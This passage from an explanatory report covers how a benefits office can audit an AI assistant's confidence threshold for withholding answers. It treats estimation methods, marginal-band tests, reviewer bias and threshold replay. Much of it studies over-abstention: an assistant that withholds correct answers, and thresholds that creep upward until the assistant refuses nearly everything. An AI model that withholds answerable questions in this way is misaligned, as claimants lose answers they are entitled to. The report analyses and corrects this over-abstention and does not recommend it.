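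Reject inference can still be good enough to set a rule. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of a system that blocks suspicious payments, compared inferred outcomes for blocked payments with the true ones. Both led to the same type of rule for releasing payments, although the rule based on inferred outcomes released a slightly wider band of them. Compared with a fixed model, the share of fraud caught rose by 12.3 percentage points with the inferred outcomes and by 15.0 with the true ones. The paper does not claim that its method identifies individual fraudulent payments, but a threshold review needs only the accuracy of groups of answers.

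If the office cannot justify a single estimate, it can calculate a range. Mansouri's method limits how much the odds of an outcome may differ between observed and missing cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 85 percent of approved hardship-loan applicants with a certain income and history repaid, or odds of 5.7 to 1. If the odds for similar refused applicants could be anywhere from half to twice as high, between 74 and 92 percent of them would have repaid. A break-even accuracy of 80 percent falls inside that range, so the office could not tell whether it refused too many. To tell, it would have to justify a tighter limit of about 1.4 times.

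Recovering some of the missing outcomes narrows the range, which is possible when another organization holds them, as when a patient goes to a different hospital. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16 percent of them. Recovering loans at random removed 16 percent of the uncertainty about the largest prediction losses, while recovering those whose outcomes could change the result most removed a median of 61 percent. The second method selects loans using only facts available before anyone sees the recovered outcomes.

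### Random release

Random release lets through a small, randomly chosen share of below-threshold answers so that auditors can observe their outcomes. This can cause losses. When Monedo approved loans at random, about 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, roughly 530 more than if they had gone bad at the same rate as loans to normally accepted applicants.

At the benefits office, 2,500 answers a month score below the threshold. If the software releases each one with a probability of 0.02, about 50 reach claimants. Each released answer counts for 1/0.02, or 50, in the estimate, because it represents itself and an average of 49 similar answers that stayed withheld. The software has to choose the answers at random, because if staff picked ones that looked safe, the released answers would be better than the rest and the weights would be wrong.

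The weights matter most when the probability of release varies, for example when the office releases more answers from the marginal band, where it most needs to know the accuracy.

| Confidence score | Answers below threshold | Release probability | Released | Right | Weight | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 up to 0.80 | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 39 | 10 | 390 |
| Below 0.75 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

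The weighted estimate is 1,390 right answers out of 2,500, or 56 percent. An unweighted average of the 90 released answers would be 59/90, or 66 percent, because more than half of the released answers come from the marginal band, which contains only a fifth of all withheld answers.

High weights also make the estimate noisy. With a release probability of 0.02 throughout, one wrongly marked answer moves the monthly figure by 2 percentage points, and the figure will typically be off by about 7 points. After a year and 600 released answers, the typical error falls to 2 points. A topic with 200 abstentions a month would yield only about four released answers.

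Releasing withheld answers may add only a little to the average cost. An answer that is 56 percent likely to be right has an expected cost of 4.4 if released, compared with 2 if handed off. Fifty such releases therefore add about 120 to a monthly total of 8,800, or 1.4 percent. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, compared a policy that never acts at random with one that does so 8 percent of the time. Random actions lowered the policy's score by 0.57 percent in one simulated world and 0.49 percent in another. The simulation did not measure how random actions affected the cash collected from full settlements.

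*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) simulated random release in a language-model agent that skips actions it predicts will be useless. The researchers ran each skipped action with a set probability and observed the result. On average, running more of them improved predictions of which actions were worthwhile, but the results varied too much to distinguish between similar probabilities. The test also ignored the cost of the extra actions.

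Average harm can be low even when one person is seriously harmed. A claimant who gets the wrong appeal deadline may lose her right to appeal, and the office's improved statistics do not help her. The office should set the release probability to zero for questions where an error could cause severe or irreversible harm, where nobody could correct it in time, or where a rule requires a human decision. Experts have to check the answers to these questions because, with none released, weighting cannot be used to estimate their accuracy.

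Most other questions the assistant receives don't need random release either, since staff can check a logged answer without sending it to anyone. Release is useful mainly for learning how claimants react, such as whether those who get an answer still phone the office.

### Estimating from the answered cases

The office could also try to estimate the accuracy of withheld answers from the accuracy of those it released. In its check of 1,000 past questions, 92 percent of answers scoring from 0.90 up to 0.95 were right, as were 85 percent of those scoring from 0.80 up to 0.90. Extending that trend predicts about 78 percent for scores from 0.75 up to 0.80, which is what staff found when they checked. But the office could not have known from the released answers alone that the trend would continue. Accuracy might have dropped sharply below 0.80 if many of the lower-scoring questions concerned a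 new rule.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, by Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, sets out when such an inference is possible. The paper imagines a customer comparing two image-recognition services. The free version of each abstains on some images, while the paid version answers on all of them. The customer wants to know how accurate each paid version is but can see only the free version's answers. The target is the counterfactual score,

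ψ = E[S]

where S is the score an answer earns, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whether or not the customer sees it. In words, ψ is the expected score if the system could not abstain.

The available data determine ψ if two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same input, whether the system abstains must be independent of whether its answer is right, which is true if the test cases played no part in training. Second, every kind of input must have some chance of getting an answer, a condition called positivity.

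A fixed threshold breaks the positivity condition because answers below it are never released. Of the office's 1,000 questions, the assistant answered 712 correctly and 38 wrongly, and withheld its answers to the other 250. Without information about the withheld answers, its counterfactual score could be anywhere from 0.71, if they were all wrong, to 0.96, if they were all right. Another year of released answers would not narrow this range.

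If abstention is partly random, Choe and colleagues estimate ψ with a doubly robust formula:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ m(x) + (1 − R) / (1 − π(x)) × (S − m(x)) ]

The sum runs over all n cases. The first term, m(x), is the predicted score for a case like x, from a model trained on the answered cases. Using m(x) alone is called the plug-in estimate. The rest of the formula corrects this estimate using S − m(x), the difference between the actual and predicted scores. R is 1 if the system abstained and 0 if it answered, so multiplying by 1 − R removes the correction for cases without a visible answer. The estimated probability of abstaining is π(x), so dividing by 1 − π(x) gives more weight to the kinds of answers that seldom appear, just as a 2 percent release gives each answer a weight of 50.

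Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 similar questions and gets 18 right, but the model predicts only 70 percent accuracy. Each visible answer has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 18 right answers add 18 × 0.3 × 5 = 27 to the total correction, and the two wrong ones subtract 2 × 0.7 × 5 = 7. Dividing the net correction of 20 by the 100 questions gives 0.20, which raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.90.

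The estimate is doubly robust because it still works if either m or π is wrong, but not if both are. If the model had correctly predicted 90 percent, the differences would have canceled out and the weight would not have mattered. With a prediction of 70 percent and a weight of 2 instead of 5, the estimate would have been 0.78 instead of the correct 0.90.

Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the truth. Two classifiers labeled 2,000 random points in a square. Each abstained 80 percent of the time near its own boundary between the labels and 20 percent of the time elsewhere. The researchers computed a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the classifiers' counterfactual scores and repeated the test 1,000 times. Valid intervals should miss the true difference in about 5 percent of the repetitions.

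| Models used for m and π | Plug-in estimate missed | Weighting alone missed | Doubly robust estimate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the combination of models, the doubly robust intervals were also half as wide as those from weighting alone. With linear models, they never contained the true value, because both m and π were wrong. In a further test, the intervals stayed reliable only when every case had at least a 20 percent chance of getting an answer. A 2 percent release is far below that level, but the office would know its release probability exactly, while the researchers had to estimate theirs.

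The method also gave the right result in a test with two fixed thresholds, which break the positivity condition. Choe and colleagues explain that the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and to have similar scores on them. An auditor cannot assume that this will be true of other classifiers. In Kozodoi and colleagues' lending data, where rejected applicants had no outcomes at all, an adapted doubly robust method estimated the rate of bad loans with a typical error of 0.117, compared with 0.036 when rejected applicants were ignored.

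Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors that use fixed rules to reveal the hidden prediction to evaluators in at least an agreed share of abstentions. Vendors would not have to reveal those predictions to customers.

### What two scores reward

The counterfactual score measures how good all of a system's answers are, but not whether it withholds the right ones. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes a measure that accounts for this, called classification quality. It is the share of cases in which the system either answers correctly or withholds an answer that would have been wrong.

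Choe and colleagues use an invented example to contrast the two scores. Classifiers A and B each receive 100 cases, and both answer the 50 easy ones correctly. On the 50 hard ones, A is right 80 percent of the time and B 60 percent, and each abstains on 40.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered and right | 58 | 56 |
| Answered and wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Withheld and right | 32 | 24 |
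| Withheld and wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Classification quality | 0.66 | 0.72 |

B has the higher classification quality because more of the answers it withheld were wrong. But A is better for users because it abstains just as often and makes fewer errors. Condessa and colleagues derived their rules for comparing two gates on the same classifier, but A and B are different classifiers.

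Even for gates on the same classifier, choosing the one with the highest classification quality can raise the total cost. According to a rule in the paper, ranking gates by quality is guaranteed to match ranking them by cost only if an abstention costs half as much as an error or the gates abstain equally often. At the benefits office, an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant answers 712 of 1,000 questions correctly and withholds 109 wrong answers, so its classification quality is 0.82. With no gate, it would answer 853 correctly, for a quality of 0.85. Choosing by classification quality would therefore mean removing the gate, which would raise the total cost from 880 to 1,470.

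To judge whether a system abstained too often, the office needs the accuracy of the withheld answers alone. It can calculate this by subtracting the share of all cases the system answered correctly from the counterfactual score, then dividing by the abstention rate. The result is (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.40 = 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. The division magnifies errors in the counterfactual score, so at an abstention rate of 25 percent, an error of 2 percentage points in that score becomes an error of 8 points in the accuracy of withheld answers.

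### Using an AI judge with logged answers

The customer in Choe and colleagues' example cannot see the withheld predictions, but an operator who logs withheld answers can, and only needs the correct answers to compare them with. If an expert could determine those, the operator can randomly choose which cases to check. Every case then has a known chance of being checked, so the positivity condition holds even if the assistant uses a fixed threshold.

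The office can supplement a small expert sample with an AI judge, a language model that marks answers right or wrong. The judge can mark all 2,500 withheld answers cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the assistant. The office can correct for this with the doubly robust formula, using the judge's marks as the predictions m and a random sample marked by experts to estimate the correction.

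Suppose the judge marks 70 percent of the 2,500 answers as right. In a random sample of 200, the judge marks 140 as right and the experts mark 156. The corrected estimate is

0.70 + (156 − 140) / 200 = 0.78

This works even if the judge is biased, as long as the experts are right and the sample is random. A judge that was too harsh on payment dates and too lenient on appeals could still produce a good overall figure, so the office would need a separate correction for each topic it wanted to assess.

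An AI judge can also abstain, by passing comparisons it is unsure about to a larger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested such a judge on pairs of answers. The best confidence threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on which larger model took over. The researchers repeatedly chose a threshold using a random set of pairs with known correct verdicts, then tested it on the remaining pairs. When they relied on the observed results alone, they lost more than two points of accuracy in 40 to 50 percent of trials, however many pairs they used. A more cautious rule, based on a statistical lower bound, reduced that share to about 5 percent with 96 or 192 pairs. Setting separate thresholds for the two sources of pairs reduced it to 0.6 percent with 96 pairs and 0.1 percent with 192. An office should therefore test a judge on its own withheld answers, topic by topic where it can, rather than rely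 on a published accuracy figure.

The judge may save less expert time than it seems to. Suppose the judge and the experts in the example disagree on 24 of the 200 answers. The corrected estimate will typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an estimate from the 200 expert marks alone. If they disagreed on more than about 18 percent of the answers, the expert marks alone would give a more precise estimate.

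## Judging whether the threshold was too cautious

An assistant can be right to withhold an answer that later proves correct. Suppose its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the office's break-even accuracy is 80 percent, so abstaining is the better choice. In seven out of ten such cases, anyone who later looks up the correct answer will find that the assistant had it. Those seven abstentions will look needlessly cautious, although the assistant had the same grounds for abstaining as in the other three.

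People make this mistake readily. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8 percent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The averages were 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The effect also appeared among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so reviewers at the benefits office may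 not see this as a mistake.

The outcomes of many similar decisions are more informative than a single outcome. Baron and Hershey compare them to cards drawn from a deck, which gradually reveal what share of the deck is red. Similarly, the office can use a few hundred withheld answers with similar scores to estimate how likely such answers are to be right, then compare that figure with the break-even accuracy.

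### The marginal-band test

A small change to the threshold affects only the cases whose scores lie close to it. The system is over-abstaining in this range if the withheld answers just below the threshold are right more often than the break-even accuracy, and under-abstaining if the released answers just above the threshold are right less often than that. Reviewers need both measurements because the accuracy above the threshold affects how they should interpret the accuracy below it.

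| Accuracy just below the threshold | Accuracy just above it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Under break-even | Over break-even | The threshold is about right |
| Over break-even | Over break-even | The threshold is too high |
| Under break-even | Under break-even | The threshold is too low |
| Over break-even | Under break-even | The score ranks cases wrongly, so moving the threshold will not help |

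The test works even if the score is not a probability. Atlassian's system for explaining business deals, which Wu describes, scores each reason by adding up weighted findings, and the total must reach 1. The highest total that falls short is 0.9, from three weak findings worth 0.3 each, so the marginal band consists of deals whose best-supported reason scores 0.9. If those reasons were right more often than the break-even accuracy, three weak findings should be enough.

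*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for abstaining is a special case, in which whoever handles the declined cases does equally well on all of them. Caseworkers may find questions near the threshold easier than those far below it, so the office should base the break-even accuracy on their error rate in the marginal band, if it can measure that.

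The office also has to decide how wide the band should be. A narrow band stays close to the threshold, where the decision would change, but contains fewer cases. A wide band can hide a drop in accuracy at lower scores. If answers scoring 0.75 to 0.80 were right 90 percent of the time and those scoring 0.70 to 0.75 only 72 percent, a single band from 0.70 to 0.80 might pass the test even though the office should lower the threshold only to 0.75.

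### An audit of 2,500 abstentions

Suppose the benefits office moves to a more accurate model but keeps the threshold at 0.80. It then audits a month's 2,500 abstentions and gets better results than in its earlier check of 1,000 questions. The penalty is still 10 for an error and 2 for a hand-off, or 2.5 for a hand-off if caseworkers get 5 percent of the questions wrong.

| Confidence score | Withheld answers | Share right | Cost of answering | Cost of handing off | Cost of handing off if caseworkers err 5% of the time |
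|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 up to 0.80 | 900 | 88% | 1,080 | 1,800 | 2,250 |
| 0.60 up to 0.70 | 700 | 79% | 1,470 | 1,400 | 1,750 |
| Below 0.60 | 900 | 45% | 4,950 | 1,800 | 2,250 |
| All | 2,500 | 70% | 7,500 | 5,000 | 6,250 |

Whether to lower the threshold a little depends on the accuracy of the answers just below it. Those scoring 0.70 to 0.80 were right 88 percent of the time, which is above the break-even accuracy of 80 percent. Giving these 900 answers would have produced 108 errors, at a cost of 1,080, while handing them off cost 1,800. Across all 2,500 withheld answers, accuracy was only 70 percent, so releasing all of them would have cost 7,500 instead of 5,000. A manager who saw only this overall figure would wrongly conclude that all the abstentions were justified.

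Whether the system should have abstained on answers scoring 0.60 to 0.70 depends on how often the caseworkers make mistakes. If they never do, abstaining costs slightly less than answering, at 1,400 against 1,470. If they err 5 percent of the time, the break-even accuracy falls to 75 percent and abstaining costs more than answering, at 1,750. The accuracy of answers scoring below 0.60 is so far from both break-even values that the verdict on them is the same under either assumption.

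Suppose also that the assistant released 1,000 answers scoring 0.80 to 0.85, and 91 percent of them were right. The assistant is therefore not abstaining too rarely, and accuracy rises with the score as it should. The threshold is too high for these scores.

Dividing the band by topic can show where the assistant abstained too often. If 500 of the 900 questions were about payment dates and the assistant got 470 of them right (94 percent), then it got 322 of the other 400 right (80.5 percent), which is practically break-even. Payment dates would account for 700 of the 720 that the office could save by releasing the whole band.

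### Infra-marginality

The overall average was misleading because it mixed cases near the threshold with cases far from it. Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. It arises in outcome tests, which Gary Becker proposed to detect bias in decisions such as lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. The repayment rate alone can't establish this, because it is an average over everyone who got a loan, and bias depends on how safe an applicant had to be to qualify.

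Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1 percent chance, while some black drivers have a 50 percent chance and the rest have a 1 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 percent. An outcome test would indicate that officers search black drivers on weaker grounds, although they apply the same standard to everyone.

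Search rates do not solve the problem, because different thresholds can produce the same figures. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71 percent of one group and find contraband in 39 percent of those searches, and search 64 percent of another group and find it in 44 percent. The more frequently searched group faces a threshold of 30 percent in both situations, but the other group's threshold is 35 percent in one and 25 percent in the other.

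Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds themselves. Their model gives each driver a probability of carrying contraband, drawn from a distribution that depends on race and police department. They assume that officers search a driver when this probability exceeds a threshold. They fitted the model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, 16 percent of searches of black drivers found contraband, compared with 13 percent for white drivers, which by itself would suggest bias against white drivers. But the estimated thresholds were 6 percent for black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues give reasons to prefer the second result but acknowledge that nobody can be sure. The model has three unknowns for each combination of race and department and only two observed rates, so the estimates depend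 partly on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

The benefits office has a score for every case and can check withheld answers directly, so it can measure accuracy at the threshold without a statistical model. Those researchers could not do this, because they couldn't see an officer's estimate for a driver or what unsearched drivers were carrying.

It would lose that advantage if it compared topics by their averages. Suppose the assistant abstains on 200 questions about payments abroad. Its answers would have been right on 79 percent of the 100 questions just below the threshold and 65 percent of the rest, for an average of 72 percent. It also abstains on 400 questions about housing, where its answers would have been right on 84 percent of the 100 questions just below the threshold and only 40 percent of the rest, for an average of 51 percent. The averages suggest that the assistant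 is more likely to be over-abstaining on payments abroad, but its accuracy just below the threshold indicates that it is over-abstaining on housing.

An auditor whose supplier provides no confidence scores can still compare thresholds between groups of cases by using two rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove that a group with both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate than another faces a higher threshold. They assume that, as the probability of success rises, a given group's share of cases either keeps rising or keeps falling. At the benefits office, if the assistant answers a smaller share of appeal questions than payment questions but gets a larger share of those answers right, it is probably applying a higher threshold to appeals.

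The condition can fail when one group's probabilities are much more spread out than the other's. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender requires a 50 percent chance of repayment from everyone. It approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other, with repayment rates of 62 and 67 percent respectively, so the test wrongly finds a double standard. They report that the condition held approximately in data from lending, education and criminal justice, but nobody has tested it on an assistant's questions. The method also only compares two thresholds, and both could be far above the break-even accuracy.

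### How many answers to check

Experts cannot mark all 2,500 withheld answers every month, so the office has to estimate the accuracy of each band from a sample. If a share p of n randomly chosen answers are right, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a sample of 162 answers with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, of which 88 percent are right, the margin of error is 5 percentage points. True accuracy is probably between 83 and 93 percent, which is above the break-even accuracy of 80 percent.

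If the office instead draws its 162 answers from all 2,500 abstentions, only about 58 will come from this band. The margin grows to 8.4 points, and the interval runs from 79.6 to 96.4 percent. The simple formula is also slightly too optimistic for small samples. The more accurate Wilson interval runs from about 77 to 94 percent, so the office could not rule out that the band is only at break-even. Either sample takes the experts about 40 hours, at 15 minutes an answer, but with the sample drawn from all abstentions, they spend nearly two-thirds of that time on answers outside the band.

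A small sample of lower-scoring answers is still worth taking, because some could be unexpectedly good. Forty answers from below 0.60 would give an estimate of 45 percent, plus or minus 15 points, which is imprecise but enough to show that the band is well below break-even.

Distinguishing 79 percent from 80 percent in the band between 0.60 and 0.70 is not worth the effort. The office would need to mark about 6,400 answers, more than nine months' worth, and if caseworkers make no mistakes, the wrong choice there costs 70 a month. Measuring the caseworkers' error rate would be more useful, since an error rate of 5 percent changes the verdict.

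### Marking the answers

Before anyone looks at the results, the office should write down the break-even accuracy, the limits of each band, the sample size and what counts as a right answer, including, for example, how to score a reply that gives the correct amount but the wrong date. It should also decide what result would justify a change, such as an interval entirely above 80 percent. A team that sets the band's limits afterward can usually find some range of scores, such as 0.73 to 0.77, that passes by luck.

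Reviewers should mark only whether each answer was right under the rules in force at the time. The office can then use the counts to judge whether the threshold was too high. Asking reviewers to judge the abstention itself would bring back hindsight bias, which affects even professionals. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored written cases from 1 to 10. The descriptions differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

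In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, a study of insurance claims in a single-payer health system, senior physicians rated other reviewers' decisions as "appropriate", "too lenient" or "too harsh". The study's safeguards are worth copying. The senior physicians did not know who had made each decision, and none of them assessed their own cases or cases from their own hospital. Similarly, no caseworker at the benefits office should assess a question that he or she answered after the hand-off.

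The marking should also be blind, like the expert check of withheld answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a model's answers first affects people's judgments. In the study, 410 online workers labeled the themes in quotations from community meetings, some with suggested labels from a language model. Those workers often adopted the suggestions, and when the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the same model, its measured performance rose significantly. The workers were no faster with the suggestions than without them. Labeling themes is more subjective than applying benefit rules, so the effect on the office's reviewers may be smaller.

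Wrong suggestions can also mislead people on questions with a definite answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where false findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent but did not change the figure for very experienced readers. An office should not count on having reviewers that experienced.

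Two people should mark each answer separately, and the record should keep both marks. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text in several languages, annotators similarly make a first judgment before seeing the model's output, and an expert then settles disagreements. Suppose two reviewers at the benefits office agree that 139 of the 162 answers are right and 15 are wrong, and disagree about 8. A third reviewer accepts 4 of the 8, for a total of 143, or 88 percent. If all 8 were wrong, the share would be 86 percent and the interval would still lie just above 80, so the disagreements don't affect the conclusion. If they all concern one rule, though, that rule is probably unclear, and the office needs to clarify it before it can judge the assistant's answers.

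Reviewers should separately mark whether the available documents were enough to answer the question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites earlier findings that language models are often right without sufficient evidence because they answer from memory. An assistant that relies on its memory of last year's payment date may be right this year but wrong next year. If the documents don't support most of the right answers in the marginal band, the office has a reason to keep withholding answers in that band even though their accuracy is above break-even.

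*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, uses only this second kind of mark. Its over-abstention rate is the share of decidable cases on which the system abstained. Like the over-conservativeness score, the rate does not measure whether the withheld answer was right. The benchmark's reference verdicts usefully separate cases that lack data from cases that are medically ambiguous, since only the first kind would benefit from more documents.

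### From the finding to the remedy

Needless abstentions can have several causes, and lowering the threshold is the right response to only some of them.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too high for the costs | Answers scoring 0.75 are right 75 percent of the time, but the break-even accuracy is only 0.70 | Lower the threshold to the break-even accuracy |
| Underconfident score | Answers scoring 0.75 are right 88 percent of the time | Recalibrate the score and keep the threshold |
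| Score that does not rank | Answers just below the threshold are right as often as those just above it, or more often | Use a different score |
| Missing documents | Abstentions cluster on one topic, with "missing evidence" as the reason | Add the documents and keep the threshold |

The office's audit suggests that the scores are underconfident, because 79 percent of answers scoring 0.60 to 0.70 were right, as were 88 percent of those scoring 0.70 to 0.80. If accuracy changes evenly between the middles of the two bands, it reaches 80 percent at a score of about 0.66. The office could recalibrate the scores so that 0.66 becomes 0.80, or leave them alone and lower the threshold to 0.66. Either change would release the same answers, because this kind of recalibration keeps the cases in the same order.

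Recalibration is usually better because it keeps the threshold equal to the break-even accuracy, which makes it easier to set other thresholds for topics with different costs. If the office did both in full, it would release answers that cost more than a hand-off. After recalibration, answers scoring 0.66 would be right only about 66 percent of the time, so releasing them would cost an average of 3.4 each, compared with 2 for a hand-off.

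If the score ranks cases poorly, the team has to look at how it is calculated. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that breaks a scientific claim into conditions and compares each one with the evidence. It supports a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. But the confidence score comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence for or against it. A claim with one strongly supported condition and two barely supported ones therefore gets the same score as a claim with three strongly supported conditions. The system is probably wrong more often on the first kind of claim, but no threshold can separate claims that have the same score. Basing the score on the weakest critical condition could give them different scores.

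For other ranking problems, a score based on several separately trained models may help. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend repeated labeling when the labels are unreliable, and methods for adapting to new data when the cases have changed.

The office can test whether missing documents caused the abstentions by taking 50 with the reason "missing evidence", giving the assistant the document that a caseworker used for each question, and running the questions again. If most of the new answers score above 0.80 and are right, the problem is in the search or the document collection. A lower threshold would have released the original answers, many of which were wrong because the assistant lacked the evidence. Fixing the search or the collection is the most promising remedy for the 900 answers in the audit that scored below 0.60, of which only 45 percent were right.

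### Replaying a new threshold on old logs

Before changing the threshold, the office can use its logs to calculate what would have happened under other thresholds. For each logged case, software compares the recorded score with the proposed threshold and labels the case as answered or handed off. The office then uses the reviewers' marks to estimate the errors. Suppose 300 of the 7,500 answers the assistant released during the audited month were wrong.

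| Threshold | Hand-offs | Errors | Total cost, hand-off at 2 | Total cost, hand-off at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,500 | 300 | 8,000 | 9,250 |
| 0.70 | 1,600 | 408 | 7,280 | 8,080 |
| 0.60 | 900 | 555 | 7,350 | 7,800 |
| None | 0 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 10,500 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the total cost under both assumptions about caseworkers, but whether 0.60 would be better still depends on their error rate. The office can therefore move to 0.70 now and measure that rate before deciding on 0.60. Selective risk would rise from 4.0 to 4.9 percent, and the office should announce this in advance so that no one later takes the extra errors as proof that the change was a mistake.

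A replay is valid only for records from the current version of the assistant, because the old model's scores had a different meaning. If the office plans to recalibrate, it has to apply the new calibration to the logged raw scores before the replay. It should also replay separately each topic that has enough marks. In the example, lowering the threshold only for payment dates would achieve nearly all of the saving.

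The replay also assumes that nothing but the gate would have changed. A claimant who gets an answer may ask a follow-up question that the log does not contain, or phone the office anyway. Caseworkers with 900 fewer questions may answer the rest sooner, which makes each remaining hand-off less burdensome. And if the assistant asked a clarifying question after abstaining, nobody knows how the conversation would have continued without it. The office can observe these effects only by trying the new threshold.

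### Introducing the change gradually

The office could begin by releasing a random fifth of the answers that score between 0.70 and 0.80, excluding topics where an error could cause serious harm. If it excludes none of the 900 answers in that range, it would release 180 in the first month. Because the software picks them at random, the office can compare how many claimants who received these answers phoned, complained or asked again with how many did so when similar questions still went to caseworkers.

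The trial also needs a stopping rule. If the band's true accuracy were only 80 percent, the break-even point, about 36 of the 180 answers would be wrong. At 88 percent, about 22 would be. If the office continues only when reviewers find at most 26 errors, a band at 80 percent accuracy would pass less than 5 percent of the time, and a band at 88 percent would pass about 87 percent of the time. After a pass, the office could release half of the band and then all of it, recording the release probability with each case. Because the trial uses new questions, it also protects against a lucky result in the original audit.

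Once the new threshold is fully in place, the band just below it will be 0.60 to 0.70. The office should then test that band, taking the caseworkers' error rate into account.

Regular reviews create a statistical problem of their own. Suppose the marginal band is exactly at break-even, and the office tests a new sample every month at the 95 percent level. Each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

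1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Adding new marks to the same sample and retesting it each time is less misleading, but ten such tests still produce at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time. A team that changes the threshold after every apparent difference will keep moving it for no reason.

One solution is to hold only one or two reviews a year, on dates fixed in advance, and another is to divide the 5 percent by the number of planned tests. With 12 tests, the multiplier in the margin of error rises from 1.96 to about 2.87, and the margin for 162 answers rises from 5 to 7.3 percentage points. The interval for the office's marginal band would run from 80.7 to 95.3 percent, which still excludes 80. Clinical trials use more efficient versions of this correction, but simple division is good enough for an office with a few reviews a year. The same correction applies when the office tests many topics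 at once, since one of ten topics may look over-cautious by chance.

### Why thresholds tend to rise

Many teams have no such schedule and change the threshold when something goes wrong. Suppose a claimant complains about a wrong answer that scored 0.93, and the manager raises the threshold to 0.94 to prevent a repeat. If 3,000 of the 7,500 released answers scored between 0.80 and 0.94, and 93 percent of them were right, the change prevents 210 errors a month, which would have cost 2,100, but creates 3,000 hand-offs, which cost 6,000.

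The change will still look like a success. If one wrong answer in 20 leads to a complaint, complaints will fall from about 15 a month to 4 or 5, and few claimants will complain about the needless hand-offs. The next complaint will concern an answer that scored above 0.94, and the manager can respond by raising the threshold again. Any threshold that lets the assistant answer questions will let through some errors, so the manager could keep raising it until the assistant abstains on nearly everything.

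Under Chow's rule, a manager who counts only errors has set the penalty for abstaining to zero. The break-even accuracy is then 1 − 0/10, or 100 percent, so the assistant should answer only when it is certain. The loss function that Abdaljalil and colleagues use for scientific claims likewise does not penalize abstention. This matters little in their experiments because they report results at many levels of coverage, but the function would be a poor basis for choosing a service's threshold.

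Some common performance measures have the same flaw. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* notes that a hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, treats an abstention like a correct answer. Withholding answers at random therefore lowers the rate without improving any decision. If the benefits assistant withheld a random 500 of its 7,500 released answers, errors would fall from 300 to about 280 and the monthly total cost would rise by 800.

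The office can counter this pressure by requiring the same evidence for raising the threshold as for lowering it. After a complaint, reviewers should check other answers with similar scores on the same topic. If the accuracy of those answers is above break-even, the office should keep the threshold where it is, but still correct the error and help the claimant. If it isn't, a rule may have changed or a document may be faulty, and the assistant should stop answering on that topic until staff have fixed the problem. A serious error may also show that the office underestimated the harm that mistakes cause on a topic. The office should then revise its estimate and recalculate the break-even accuracy for that topic, instead of raising the threshold for every question.

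## Unequal and deliberate abstention

The benefits office's audit found that the threshold was too high for claimants as a whole. A single threshold that suits the whole population can still fail one group within it. The assistant may answer a smaller share of that group's questions, make more errors in the answers it gives that group, or both.

### How a higher threshold can hurt a group

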